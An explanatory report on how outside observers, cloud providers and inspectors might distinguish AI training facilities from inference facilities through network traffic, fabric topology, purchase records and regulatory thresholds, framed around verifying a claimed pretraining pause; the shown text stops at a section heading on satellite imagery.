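# Telling AI training facilities from inference facilities by their networks, purchases and power use

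## What training and inference ask of a network

AI data centers mainly do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training computes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, from data. In debates about regulation, the word usually means pretraining, the long first run over a very large body of text that produces a new model. Inference, also called serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. Both use accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and an operator can often switch the same accelerators from one job to the other. But the two jobs load the network very differently. Thousands of accelerators training a model together exchange data at every step, while accelerators serving a finished model work in fairly small groups, and the groups send each other almost nothing. That difference might let an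 outsider tell what a facility is for without reading the company's code.

The need to tell training from inference arises when a developer says it has paused training but still serves customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in that position at the end of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to the current models. OpenAI had paused some training runs in August, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.

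A reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) came close to asking how outsiders could check that such a pause was real. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause would bring out a whistleblower. That may be right, and Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, but a rival government would probably want further evidence.

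A pause of this sort does not produce idle chips, which would be easy to recognize. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that the delay leaves research and development running. The accelerators stay busy with customers, experiments and the later stages of training. Anthropic's announcement therefore falls between two kinds of verification that Lui (2026) distinguishes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. Inference-only verification would establish that the monitored chips only run permitted models. Training verification would allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, such as a ceiling on total computation.

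The tools for either task are immature. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that if governments agreed now to halt training, they would most likely have to switch off their data centers, and would check on each other with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to run again.

### Three observers

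The evidence available for a check depends on who carries it out. Outsiders have no cooperation from the operator, the organization that runs the facility and makes claims about its use, so they work from satellite images, permits, purchases and whatever they can learn about the site's electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites can detect the construction of data centers and power infrastructure. They doubt that images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, or sometimes even from other industrial buildings. It is even harder to distinguish training from inference using the same images.

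A cloud provider that rents accelerators to a developer knows how many it has rented out, for how long and on what network. It can also collect telemetry, the readings that chips and servers produce as they run, which *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses to classify workloads. A developer that runs its own site holds these records itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each AI company to disclose how its computing divides between research and serving, and to keep a database of every workload and the GPU-hours it used, which somebody would then have to audit.

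The third observer is an inspector with physical access, who can count chips, trace cables, put up cameras and attach sensors that measure power or the traffic between servers. The inspector can also install a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a link for later checking. Scher and Thiergart consider a case where the inspector acts for a foreign government and the operator has a state's resources with which to cheat. The operator is understandably reluctant to open its code, since the code and weights may be among the most sensitive things a government possesses, so measurements from outside the chip are attractive.

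### The networks in a facility

Accelerators sit in servers, often eight to a server, and engineers call each server a node. The fastest links form the scale-up network. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines a scale-up system by its performance, as one tightly coupled group of accelerators with high bandwidth and short, predictable delays. It may span a single server, a rack or several racks. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in a rack with copper cable, and a Google pod can hold more than 9,000 TPUs.

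The scale-out network, or backend network, connects servers and racks across a building, usually over InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet. It links many thousands of accelerators but gives each one less bandwidth than the scale-up network does. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes both layers in the servers on which the Chinese company DeepSeek runs its models, with Nvidia's NVLink inside each server and InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second between servers.

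Customers' requests arrive over a third, more ordinary network called the frontend, which also carries administrative and often storage traffic. nacicankaya cautions in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that there is no standard layout. Some operators use separate switches for storage, computation and outside traffic, while others combine some of these, so an inspector has to establish what each cable carries before readings from it are of much use.

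The fiber links between sites normally have far less capacity per accelerator than the networks inside each building. They still matter, because Scher and Thiergart expect progress in distributed training to let many data centers function as one.

### One training step

Training at scale uses many copies of the same model. At each step, every copy runs a forward pass on its own batch of text. The text is represented by numbers called activations, which the model's layers turn into predictions of the next token, a word or piece of a word. A backward pass then works back through the layers from the errors in those predictions and computes a gradient for each weight. The gradient is a number that gives the direction and size of the correction to that weight.

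The copies have processed different text, so their gradients differ. In an operation called an all-reduce they combine them, and every copy receives the same result. All copies then make the same correction and start the next step with identical weights. Without that exchange the copies would drift apart, and the operator would end up with many separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data. (Low-communication training tolerates some drift and synchronizes only occasionally.)

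The size of the exchange is easy to estimate. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, write the gradient payload as

S = P × s

where P is the number of weights and s the number of bytes for each gradient value. The amount of text does not appear in the formula. A copy that has processed a thousand tokens and a copy that has processed a million have gradients of the same size to share.

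Training uses many copies of a model mainly to finish sooner, since memory alone requires far fewer GPUs. Xu and colleagues calculate lower bounds for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on Nvidia's H100. Holding the weights for inference takes at least 13 GPUs, while training needs at least 102 because it also has to store gradients and the optimizer's running records. Finishing the training in 60 days takes at least 18,478, and Meta reported using more than 16,000. Adding copies is the usual way to get from about a hundred accelerators to many thousands, and the copies have to stay synchronized.

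### One inference request

An inference request has two phases. In prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, using the cache in a new pass through the model for each token. Prefill involves large messages and needs sustained bandwidth. Decode is more sensitive to delay, because a late message makes the customer wait longer for the next token.

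The weights do not change during inference, so copies of a model serving different customers have no gradients to combine and do not need to communicate with each other.

Some operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. DeepSeek has used units of 32 GPUs for prefill and units of 144 for decode. Each unit works as one large machine with its own copy of the model. The prefill unit has to send each request's KV cache, which is much larger than the text it represents, to the decode unit.

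### What each kind of parallelism sends

Engineers divide the work among accelerators in four main ways, and a large model may use several at once. One applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The table follows Xu and colleagues' account.

| Kind of parallelism | What it divides | Traffic in training | Traffic in inference |
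|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The input, among copies of the model | Gradients or pieces of the weights, every step | No synchronization; copies answer separate requests |
| Tensor | Single operations within a layer | Activations and partial results, very often | Activations and partial results, very often |
| Pipeline | The layers, into consecutive stages | Activations forward and their gradients backward, between neighboring stages | Activations forward |
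| Expert | The experts of a layer | Token data to the chosen experts and back | Token data to the chosen experts and back |

Inference uses all four forms of parallelism. Data parallelism is the only one whose traffic between accelerators disappears in inference, and the whole case for telling training from inference by their networks depends on that difference.

DeepSeek's practice shows how misleading the other rows could be. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers, without tensor parallelism. To serve the model, it spread the experts of a decode unit over 144 GPUs in 18 servers, so expert parallelism spanned more machines in inference than in training. An inspector who found heavy InfiniBand traffic between two of those servers would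 learn very little without knowing whether it stayed within one copy of the model or passed between copies.

### Gradients against tokens

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) quantify the difference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using DeepSeek-R1, which has the same 671 billion parameters.

Take training first. In BF16, a number format that uses two bytes per value, the gradients come to 671 billion × 2 bytes, or about 1.34 terabytes. A copy of the model sends that much and receives that much at every step. If a step lasts 10 seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, the traffic averages

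2 × 1.342 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

for each copy. The sending half alone would keep almost three 400-gigabit links fully occupied.

For inference they consider a serving unit, the smallest group of accelerators that together runs one copy of the model, with 72 GPUs. They assume 10,000 tokens per second from each GPU, near the top of what current hardware achieves with this model, and two bytes per token:

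72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

The training figure is about 190,000 times larger than the inference figure. Sarbakysh and Moskvin round the two to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, and they measured a gap of similar size in traffic on a small cluster.

The ratio stays large under less favorable assumptions. Two bytes per token is a low estimate. nacicankaya found that in the format OpenAI uses to stream answers to customers' software, the labels around each token bring it to roughly 250 bytes. At that rate the 72 GPUs would send about 1.8 × 10⁸ bytes per second, and the ratio would fall to about 1,500. If the training steps also took 100 seconds instead of 10, the ratio would still be about 150. Avesani and colleagues caution that the number of bytes training sends over the network depends not only on the payload but also on the algorithm that combines the gradients and on the network's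 layout. That could shift the estimate by a factor that is small compared with the gap.

The calculation also makes a more important assumption, that the developer is doing full-weight pretraining, in which every weight receives a gradient at every step. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves through feedback on its own attempts, is mostly inference with a modest amount of weight updating. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of weights, has much less to synchronize. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether limits on traffic would stop reinforcement learning or LoRA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation as fine-tuning grows more powerful and developers get more capability from computation at inference time.

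The calculation also assumes that the observer measures traffic at a boundary around a whole copy of the model. A tighter boundary would cut through a serving unit, and the heavy tensor-parallel or expert-parallel traffic of ordinary inference would cross it. A boundary between DeepSeek's prefill and decode units would cause a milder version of this problem, because the KV cache would cross it.

A boundary that is too wide has the opposite problem, because all the copies of the model may fit inside it and the gradients never cross it. This could realistically happen with Google's hardware. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take 7,925 of Google's TPU7x chips. One pod can hold 9,000 or more, so nacicankaya concludes that an entire frontier training run could finish without any traffic passing a tap at the pod's edge.

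### What a facility could do and what it is doing

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to show that a set of chips is not carrying out a large training run. The operator can show that the chips are incapable of it, because there are too few of them or the links between them are too slow. Or, if the chips are capable of it, the operator can show that they were used for something else.

Evidence of a facility's capability comes from the number and type of its accelerators, its switches and cables, and the layout of the site. These change slowly and are expensive to fake. Distributed training weakens this evidence, because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips, each unremarkable alone, might carry out a large run together. Evidence of use comes from traffic, power draw, telemetry and workload records. It can change within minutes, and a determined operator may be able to disguise it cheaply.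 Scher and Thiergart give the example of slowing a training run by 20 percent so that its readings resemble those of inference, a slowdown they think a state would accept.

An outsider mostly gets evidence of what a facility is capable of, whereas a provider or an inspector can also get evidence of how it is used. A bandwidth cap, an enforced limit on the traffic leaving a group of accelerators, would let an inspector check capability rather than rely on evidence of use. The inspector would need to confirm that the cap was in place and that traffic could not bypass it, but would have much less need to know what the chips were computing.

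Anthropic's claim of a delay concerns how facilities were used. The facilities that would have started the run in November presumably had the same chips and cables in December, so a satellite image or purchase order would look the same whether or not the company kept its word. To confirm the delay from the facilities themselves, an observer would need readings or records covering those six weeks from every site large enough for the run.

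## What the wiring inside a facility shows

A facility's network drawings list its switches, their ports and the cables between them. An inspector who has these drawings and can walk the halls to check them can work out how many accelerators could exchange data fast enough to train one model together. The operator cannot easily change the wiring between visits. Cisco (2026), in a reference design for AI clusters, warns that re-cabling takes a long time and means shutting the cluster down.

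### How far a network of switches can reach

A switch has a limited number of ports, so connecting thousands of accelerators takes several layers of switches. The usual arrangement is a Clos network, also called a fat tree. Leaf switches at the bottom connect to the accelerators' network cards. Spine switches connect the leaves, and a third layer can connect groups of leaves and spines. In a non-blocking network, every switch below the top layer has as much bandwidth going up as going down, so all the accelerators can send at full speed at once.

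The number of ports sets the size of such a network. Call it k. Each leaf uses k/2 ports for accelerators and k/2 for spines. Each spine has k ports and can therefore reach k leaves, so two tiers hold

k × k/2 = k²/2 accelerators.

With three tiers, k/2 leaves and k/2 middle switches form a group of (k/2)² accelerators. Each top switch can reach k groups, which gives

k × k²/4 = k³/4 accelerators.

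Vendors' designs follow these formulas. IP Infusion's *1,024-GPU Rail-Optimized Ethernet Fabric* (2026) gives a two-tier limit of 2,048 GPUs for 64-port switches, and Cisco gives a limit of 8,192 for 128-port switches.

However, k is partly the operator's choice. A current switch that carries 51.2 terabits per second can offer 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) or 512 ports at 100 Gb/s. The operator can split each accelerator's 800 Gb/s connection into slower links and connect each link to a separate parallel network, called a plane. Every accelerator keeps its full bandwidth, and with more ports per switch, the network can grow much larger before it needs another tier.

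| Ports per switch | Speed of each port | Planes needed for 800 Gb/s per accelerator | Limit with two tiers | Limit with three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 800 Gb/s | 1 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 128 | 400 Gb/s | 2 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 256 | 200 Gb/s | 4 | 32,768 | about 4.2 million |
| 512 | 100 Gb/s | 8 | 131,072 | about 33.6 million |

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI and Microsoft chose planes for their largest training clusters. A two-tier network with eight planes can connect 100,000 GPUs at full bandwidth, with shorter delays and three-fifths as many switches as a three-tier network. Nvidia reaches the same conclusion from its own large clusters in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026). An inspector therefore can't infer from a missing third tier that a site is small, since two tiers of the same switches could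 connect 2,000 GPUs or 130,000.

### Finding the largest connected block

A better measure is the largest connected block at a given bandwidth per accelerator. This is the largest group in which all accelerators can send at that rate simultaneously, whichever other members they send to.

To find where a block ends, the inspector first adds up each accelerator's network bandwidth across all planes. The inspector then moves up the drawing one tier at a time, dividing the bandwidth that leaves each group of switches by the number of accelerators below it. If the result is at least the chosen rate, the groups that meet at that tier belong to one block. If not, the block ends there. Choosing a lower rate usually gives a larger block, so the inspector should try several rates.

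Some layouts make the block look smaller than it is. Many clusters use rails, in which the first GPU of every server connects to one leaf switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. Normally the spines join the rails. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a training cluster with a cheaper rails-only layout, which leaves out this connection for general traffic. Data can still move between rails inside a server, over the scale-up network. An inspector who followed only the cables between switches would count several small networks instead of one large one.

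The frontend network can also join blocks that look separate. In Cisco's design for larger clusters, each unit of 512 GPUs has 4,800 Gb/s of frontend bandwidth to the rest of the site, or about 9 Gb/s per GPU, mostly for storage. Two units with no backend cables between them would still form one block, connected at about 9 Gb/s per GPU.

Cisco advises buyers to install all the spine switches for a cluster's planned size at the start, so a site may have unused ports. A site planned for 16 units of 512 GPUs, with only 14 installed, would already have all 64 spines, each with 16 empty ports. The inspector should record both the block that exists today and the larger one that the installed switches could support.

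The fat-tree formulas do not apply to Google's training pods, which use a torus, a grid in which each chip links directly to its neighbors and the edges wrap around. The inspector can instead count the links that cross the middle of the pod and divide their combined bandwidth by the number of chips on one side.

### The Llama 3 cluster

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually full details of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3. Each rack held 16 H100 GPUs, and each pod held 192 racks, or 3,072 GPUs. Every GPU had a 400 Gb/s connection, and the network inside a pod was non-blocking. Eight pods made up the cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. The switches above the pods had an oversubscription ratio of 1:7, as Meta writes it, so each GPU had about 57 Gb/s when all of them sent data between pods at once.

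The largest connected block was therefore 3,072 GPUs at 400 Gb/s and about 24,000 at 50 Gb/s. Meta used up to 16,384 of these GPUs to pretrain the 405-billion-weight model. An inspector who set the threshold at 100 Gb/s would have found a largest block of 3,072 GPUs, less than a fifth of the number used in that training run.

Meta's published settings show why the narrow top tier was enough. One copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, so each GPU handled about 3.2 billion weights. At every step it had to send gradients at four bytes per weight and pass on updated weights at, presumably, two bytes each. That is about 19 gigabytes. At the speed Meta reports, a step over 16 million tokens took roughly six seconds, so the average was

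19 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 6 s ≈ 25 Gb/s

for each GPU, less than half of what the top tier offered.

Training could run with much less bandwidth between pods. If all the copies of the model in a pod first add up their gradients, only one combined set has to leave the pod. For this model that is 405 billion × 4 bytes, or 1.62 terabytes per step. Over six seconds it averages about 2.2 terabits per second, or 0.7 Gb/s for each of 3,072 GPUs, which six 400 Gb/s links could carry between two pods. A real system would need more, because much of the gradient data becomes available late in the step and eight pods exchange more than two do. But the estimate suggests that an inspector can safely call two large pods separate only if the bandwidth between them is very low, probably below what an ordinary frontend network provides.

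### Training fabrics now

Training networks have since become larger and less oversubscribed at the top. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network Meta built for Llama 4, which joins more than 100,000 GPUs in several nearby buildings. Meta reduced the oversubscription between zones of a building from 1:7 to 1:2.8 and also used 1:2.8 between buildings. If each GPU still has 400 Gb/s, it gets about 143 Gb/s when all GPUs send across zones at once.

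A message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes keeping each copy of the model inside one zone or building to limit the effect of this delay, so only the exchange between copies travels farther. An inspector with drawings of only one building could miss most of such a cluster.

OpenAI's network is a more recent example. Araujo and colleagues report a production pretraining job on 50,000 GPUs and another pretraining job on 75,000. The cluster that ran the smaller job uses Nvidia GB200s, each with 800 Gb/s split over four planes in two tiers. The table above shows that one non-blocking network of this kind can hold only 32,768 GPUs, so the site must reach 50,000 in some other way, perhaps with separate rails, some oversubscription or links between clusters. An inspector would need the drawings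 to find out which, and the size of the block at 800 Gb/s depends on the answer.

### Inference systems that look similar

None of this equipment is used only for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that used the same Nvidia NVL72 racks for training and for its core inference capacity, with 400 Gb/s of bandwidth from each GPU to other racks. Pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for about 22 days. A later reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs on inference for every one on training. Roughly four-fifths of the GPUs in that stage were therefore running a model to attempt tasks.

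Training and inference can also use the same servers and software. Cisco sells a server with eight AMD GPUs for training, fine-tuning and inference. Meta uses one communication library for both training and inference. Si and colleagues report that it shortened the time to generate answers with Llama 4 Maverick by 15 to 80 percent, depending on how they spread the model across machines. An inspector may also find fast backend links at a site that only serves customers, because serving units such as DeepSeek's span many servers.

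Serving units may grow further. Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, simulated the processing of long prompts on groups of up to 1,152 GPUs. Copper cable limits today's fastest links to about one rack, so they modeled optical links that extend the scale-up network across many racks. In the best results from each set of simulations, with prompts of up to a million tokens, the optical systems were 2.2 to 4.5 times faster than existing kinds of hardware. Nobody has built these systems, but the speedups give operators a commercial reason to want large, fast blocks for inference alone.

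A serving unit of 1,152 accelerators is still far smaller than a pretraining job on 50,000. Since separate serving units hardly communicate, an operator who planned only to serve models would have little reason to pay for full bandwidth among tens of thousands of accelerators. An inspector who finds a fully connected block that large has fairly good evidence that the owner wanted at least the option of training. The evidence is weaker if the owner has moved an old training cluster to serving, or if a cloud provider built the site before it knew what its tenants would do.

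### Whether the chips are a better clue

Google's 2026 accelerators include one chip mainly for training, the TPU 8t, and another mainly for inference, the TPU 8i. Google Cloud presents the TPU 8t as its pretraining chip and connects up to 9,600 of them in a torus. A TPU 8i pod holds 36 groups, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, and ServeTheHome reports that each group has eight trays of four chips, for a total of 1,152 chips per pod.

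The wiring also differs. The 8i can use a layout called Boardfly, which replaces the torus's regular grid with one that has shorter routes between distant chips. Converge Digest reports that the longest route in a 1,024-chip system falls from 16 hops to seven. Shorter routes suit inference with mixture-of-experts models, because their tokens may have to reach an expert anywhere in the pod. An inspector could probably recognize the two layouts from the drawings, and the chips are even easier to identify.

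Neither clue shows that a site cannot train models. Google Cloud states that both systems "support the full AI lifecycle." StorageReview notes that they share a host platform and a data center fabric, and ServeTheHome notes that the 8i supports several layouts besides Boardfly. A building full of 8i pods is probably there to serve models, but if the fabric between the pods is fast enough, the operator could presumably train on them less efficiently.

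More specialized hardware is a stronger clue. Madhavan and colleagues list Nvidia's Rubin CPX and Groq LPX, along with chips from Cerebras and d-Matrix, as designs for inference or for one of its phases. A hall containing only chips specialized for decode would be a poor place for pretraining. But a product's label doesn't prove that it is unsuited to training. Cerebras, for example, has trained language models on its own machines. Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that developers should start work early on chips that can only run inference. Under a treaty, an inspector would need that restriction to be built into the chip and tested against tampering.

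At the many sites with general-purpose GPUs, the chip type gives almost no information about whether the site is used for training or inference, and the size of the block remains the better indicator.

### Where rules have drawn the line

US regulators tried to write a network test into law in 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from owners of large computing clusters. Until the department set its own criteria, the order applied to clusters of machines in a single data center that were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" and had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of other machines or switches joins them.

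In September 2024, Commerce proposed its own rule, which would have required quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal raised the network threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024) but kept the capacity threshold at 10²⁰ (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*). The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

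A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), uses a stricter definition. It would require states to declare every "covered chip cluster" and open it to monitoring. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or combined memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on a task together.

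The table applies each definition to a large site that only serves models, and to ten clusters of 12,000 H100s in different cities.

| Rule | Large inference site | Ten linked clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered, if capacity reaches 10²⁰ operations per second | Not covered; each is in a different data center and too small alone |
| Commerce proposal | Covered on the same condition | Not covered if the links between cities stay at or below 300 Gbit/s |
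| Draft treaty | Covered | Covered; each cluster is already far over the limit |

The two American tests cover inference sites because they are based on what a site's machines could do. A site reaches 10²⁰ operations per second with about 101,000 H100s, at the draft treaty's figure of 989 trillion for each, or with about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s using eight-bit arithmetic. The network condition would exclude very few of these sites, since even Cisco's frontend network uses 200 Gb/s links, which exceed the executive order's threshold.

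The same tests would have missed the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3, its best model of 2024. The cluster's 24,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly a quarter of the threshold, or half of it in eight-bit arithmetic. Yet the rule could have covered a site that never trained a model.

Splitting a GPU's bandwidth across planes also makes speed thresholds hard to apply. OpenAI's cluster gives each GPU 800 Gbit/s over four 200 Gbit/s links, so no link exceeds 300 Gbit/s. In an eight-plane version, each link runs at exactly 100 Gbit/s, which is not "over 100." A regulator would presumably add the planes together, but the order does not specify whether the number applies to a link, a network card or a whole server. A definition based on the largest connected block at a stated bandwidth per accelerator would avoid this ambiguity.

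The draft treaty avoids most of these gaps by setting the limit so low that it barely separates training from inference. One server with eight B200s would exceed both the computing and memory limits, so practically every serving unit for a large model would be monitored. Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because a group that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, above which the treaty prohibits training runs.

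The treaty is harder to apply to clusters of 16 H100s or fewer in different places. If the links between them stay below 25 Gbit/s, they count as one cluster only if they are networked to work together. This rule covers small clusters that are used jointly, but an inspector cannot tell from the drawings of one small site whether it is part of such a group.

### What an inspector can rule out

If a block really is isolated, its size can rule out a large pretraining run. Xu and colleagues calculated that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take 18,478 H100s. By the same arithmetic, a single pod of 3,072 H100s would need about a year, and one rack of 72 B200s, each a little more than twice as fast as an H100, would need about 18 years. An operator with only such racks and no usable connection between them could fine-tune models or train small ones, but could not pretrain a frontier model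 in a useful time.

Showing that the block is isolated is difficult. Cisco's design for 32,768 GPUs has about 98,000 cables in the backend network alone, and the earlier estimate suggests that six fast links could join two large pods. If an operator hid six undeclared cables among those 98,000, an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 6 percent chance of finding any. The operator might not need to hide anything if the pods already share a frontend network. Physical barriers between pods would make an inspection more reliable, as would equipment that measures or limits the traffic between them.

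Establishing that accelerators are connected is much easier. An inspector who finds 50,000 GPUs linked in one block at hundreds of gigabits per second can be confident that the site could host a frontier training run, but not that it is hosting one.

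## What purchases, satellite images and permits show

An observer who cannot enter a facility has to rely on purchase records, satellite images, permits and utility filings, without network drawings. These sources are fairly good evidence of how many accelerators a site could hold, but much weaker evidence of how the operator has connected them.

### Counting switches and optics

Suppose the observer learns of every switch and optical transceiver bought for a site with 32,768 accelerators. (A transceiver is the module at each end of a fiber link that turns electrical signals into light and back.) Each accelerator has one network port, and each switch has 64.

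In a non-blocking three-tier network, each leaf switch serves 32 accelerators, so the site needs 1,024 leaves. It also needs 1,024 switches in the middle tier and 512 at the top, where all 64 ports face downward. The total is 2,560 switches. Each accelerator requires one link to a leaf, one from a leaf to the middle tier and one from the middle tier to the top. If every link is optical, each needs a transceiver at both ends, so the operator needs six transceivers per accelerator.

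Suppose the operator instead builds 16 separate pods of 2,048 accelerators, which would be enough for serving. The top tier disappears, and the 1,024 leaves need only 512 spines above them. The order falls to 1,536 switches and four transceivers per accelerator. An observer would easily notice the difference of about 65,000 transceivers.

A real training network can fall very close to the isolated pods, however. With 1:7 oversubscription at the top, as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the top tier has only a seventh of a link per accelerator:

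2 × (1 + 1 + 1/7) ≈ 4.3 link ends per accelerator.

The observer would have to recognize a training cluster from an order with 7 percent more transceivers.

The count cannot distinguish a multi-plane network from isolated pods. With four planes, two tiers of switches can join all 32,768 accelerators at full bandwidth. Such a network uses fewer switches than a three-tier one, and Araujo and colleagues calculate that it needs only two-thirds of the optics. In this example, the order is 1,536 switches and four transceivers per accelerator, the same as for the sixteen isolated pods.

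| Network for 32,768 accelerators | Switches | Transceivers per accelerator | Largest block at full bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, non-blocking | 2,560 | 6 | 32,768 |
| Three tiers, 1:7 at the top | about 1,680 | about 4.3 | one pod |
| Two tiers, four planes | 1,536 | 4 | 32,768 |
| Sixteen isolated pods | 1,536 | 4 | 2,048 |
| One switch per 64 accelerators, nothing above | 512 | 2 | 64 |

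According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), the company already trains frontier models on networks of this kind, including at its site in Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites.

A very small order is more informative. If the operator had bought only 512 switches, its backend network could not join more than 64 accelerators, and any large training run would have to use the frontend. But an observer would need a complete list of purchases to be sure of this, and an outsider is unlikely to have one.

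### What a full fabric costs

An operator that only serves models doesn't need a full fabric, but leaving it out saves fairly little money. *Opus* (2026), a design study for optical training networks, uses prices of about $1,041 for an 800 Gb/s switch port with built-in optics and $879 for a separate transceiver. The non-blocking three-tier network has two more switch ports per accelerator than the isolated pods do, so the difference is

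2 × $1,041 × 32,768 ≈ $68 million.

The whole site would cost roughly $2.4 billion, so the operator would save about 3 percent by building isolated pods. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives a power density of about 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which makes about 64 megawatts for 32,768 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group studies data centers, uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

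Many operators would probably pay 3 percent more to keep the option of training. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes a non-blocking fat tree at 800 Gb/s for the company's GB200 and GB300 deployments globally, without limiting it to training sites. An operator that uses planes may pay nothing extra.

### Links that an optics count misses

Short links often use copper, which needs no optical transceivers. If the links between accelerators and leaves are copper, a non-blocking three-tier network needs four transceivers per accelerator, as many as isolated pods need with optical links throughout. The scale-up network may also use copper and so add nothing to the transceiver count. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* describes about 5,000 copper cables inside one 72-GPU rack.

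Other equipment inflates the count. The same rack has 36 frontend network cards, one for every two GPUs, and linking them to their first switches adds one link end per accelerator. That is over three times the 0.3 difference between the oversubscribed training network and isolated pods. A stock of spares could also hide that difference. The observer also needs to know the exact model of each transceiver, because one module may carry several links. Araujo and colleagues mention one on an OpenAI switch that carried four, each to a different server.

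Few public figures exist for optics per accelerator. *Nvidia reveals plan to scale AI 'factories' with co-packaged optics* (2025) reports one from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in March 2025 that each GPU needs six transceivers, together costing $6,000 and drawing 180 watts. Six matches the count for a non-blocking three-tier network. But Huang was introducing switches with built-in optics, which need no separate transceivers on the switch side. By the accounting in *Opus*, a network of these switches needs one separate transceiver per accelerator, however many tiers it has. An observer could then learn nothing about the layout from transceiver orders and would have to count switches.

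*Opus* proposes a training network that replaces ordinary switches with optical circuit switches, which connect fibers directly and change the connections between phases of a training step. It would need only one transceiver per accelerator, so the order would look smaller than one for the isolated pods. In a simulation with 2,048 GPUs, training took about 11 percent longer than on a conventional network. The hardware test used only eight GPUs, so this design is unlikely to explain a small order today, though it might in the future.

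Company accounts are not detailed enough for any of these counts. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that $43.0 billion of Nvidia's $51.2 billion in data center revenue came from computing products in the quarter that ended in October 2025, which leaves about $8.2 billion for networking. Networking revenue had grown 162 percent in a year and computing revenue 56 percent. Eberly's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* attributes the networking growth to Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network. Inference uses all three, so the growth does not by itself show a boom in training networks.

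Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026. That total doesn't show where the equipment went, and a large customer can split one bulk order among many buildings. To use purchase data, a verifier would need delivery records for each site, probably from both suppliers and operators under a legal duty to report.

### What is visible from above

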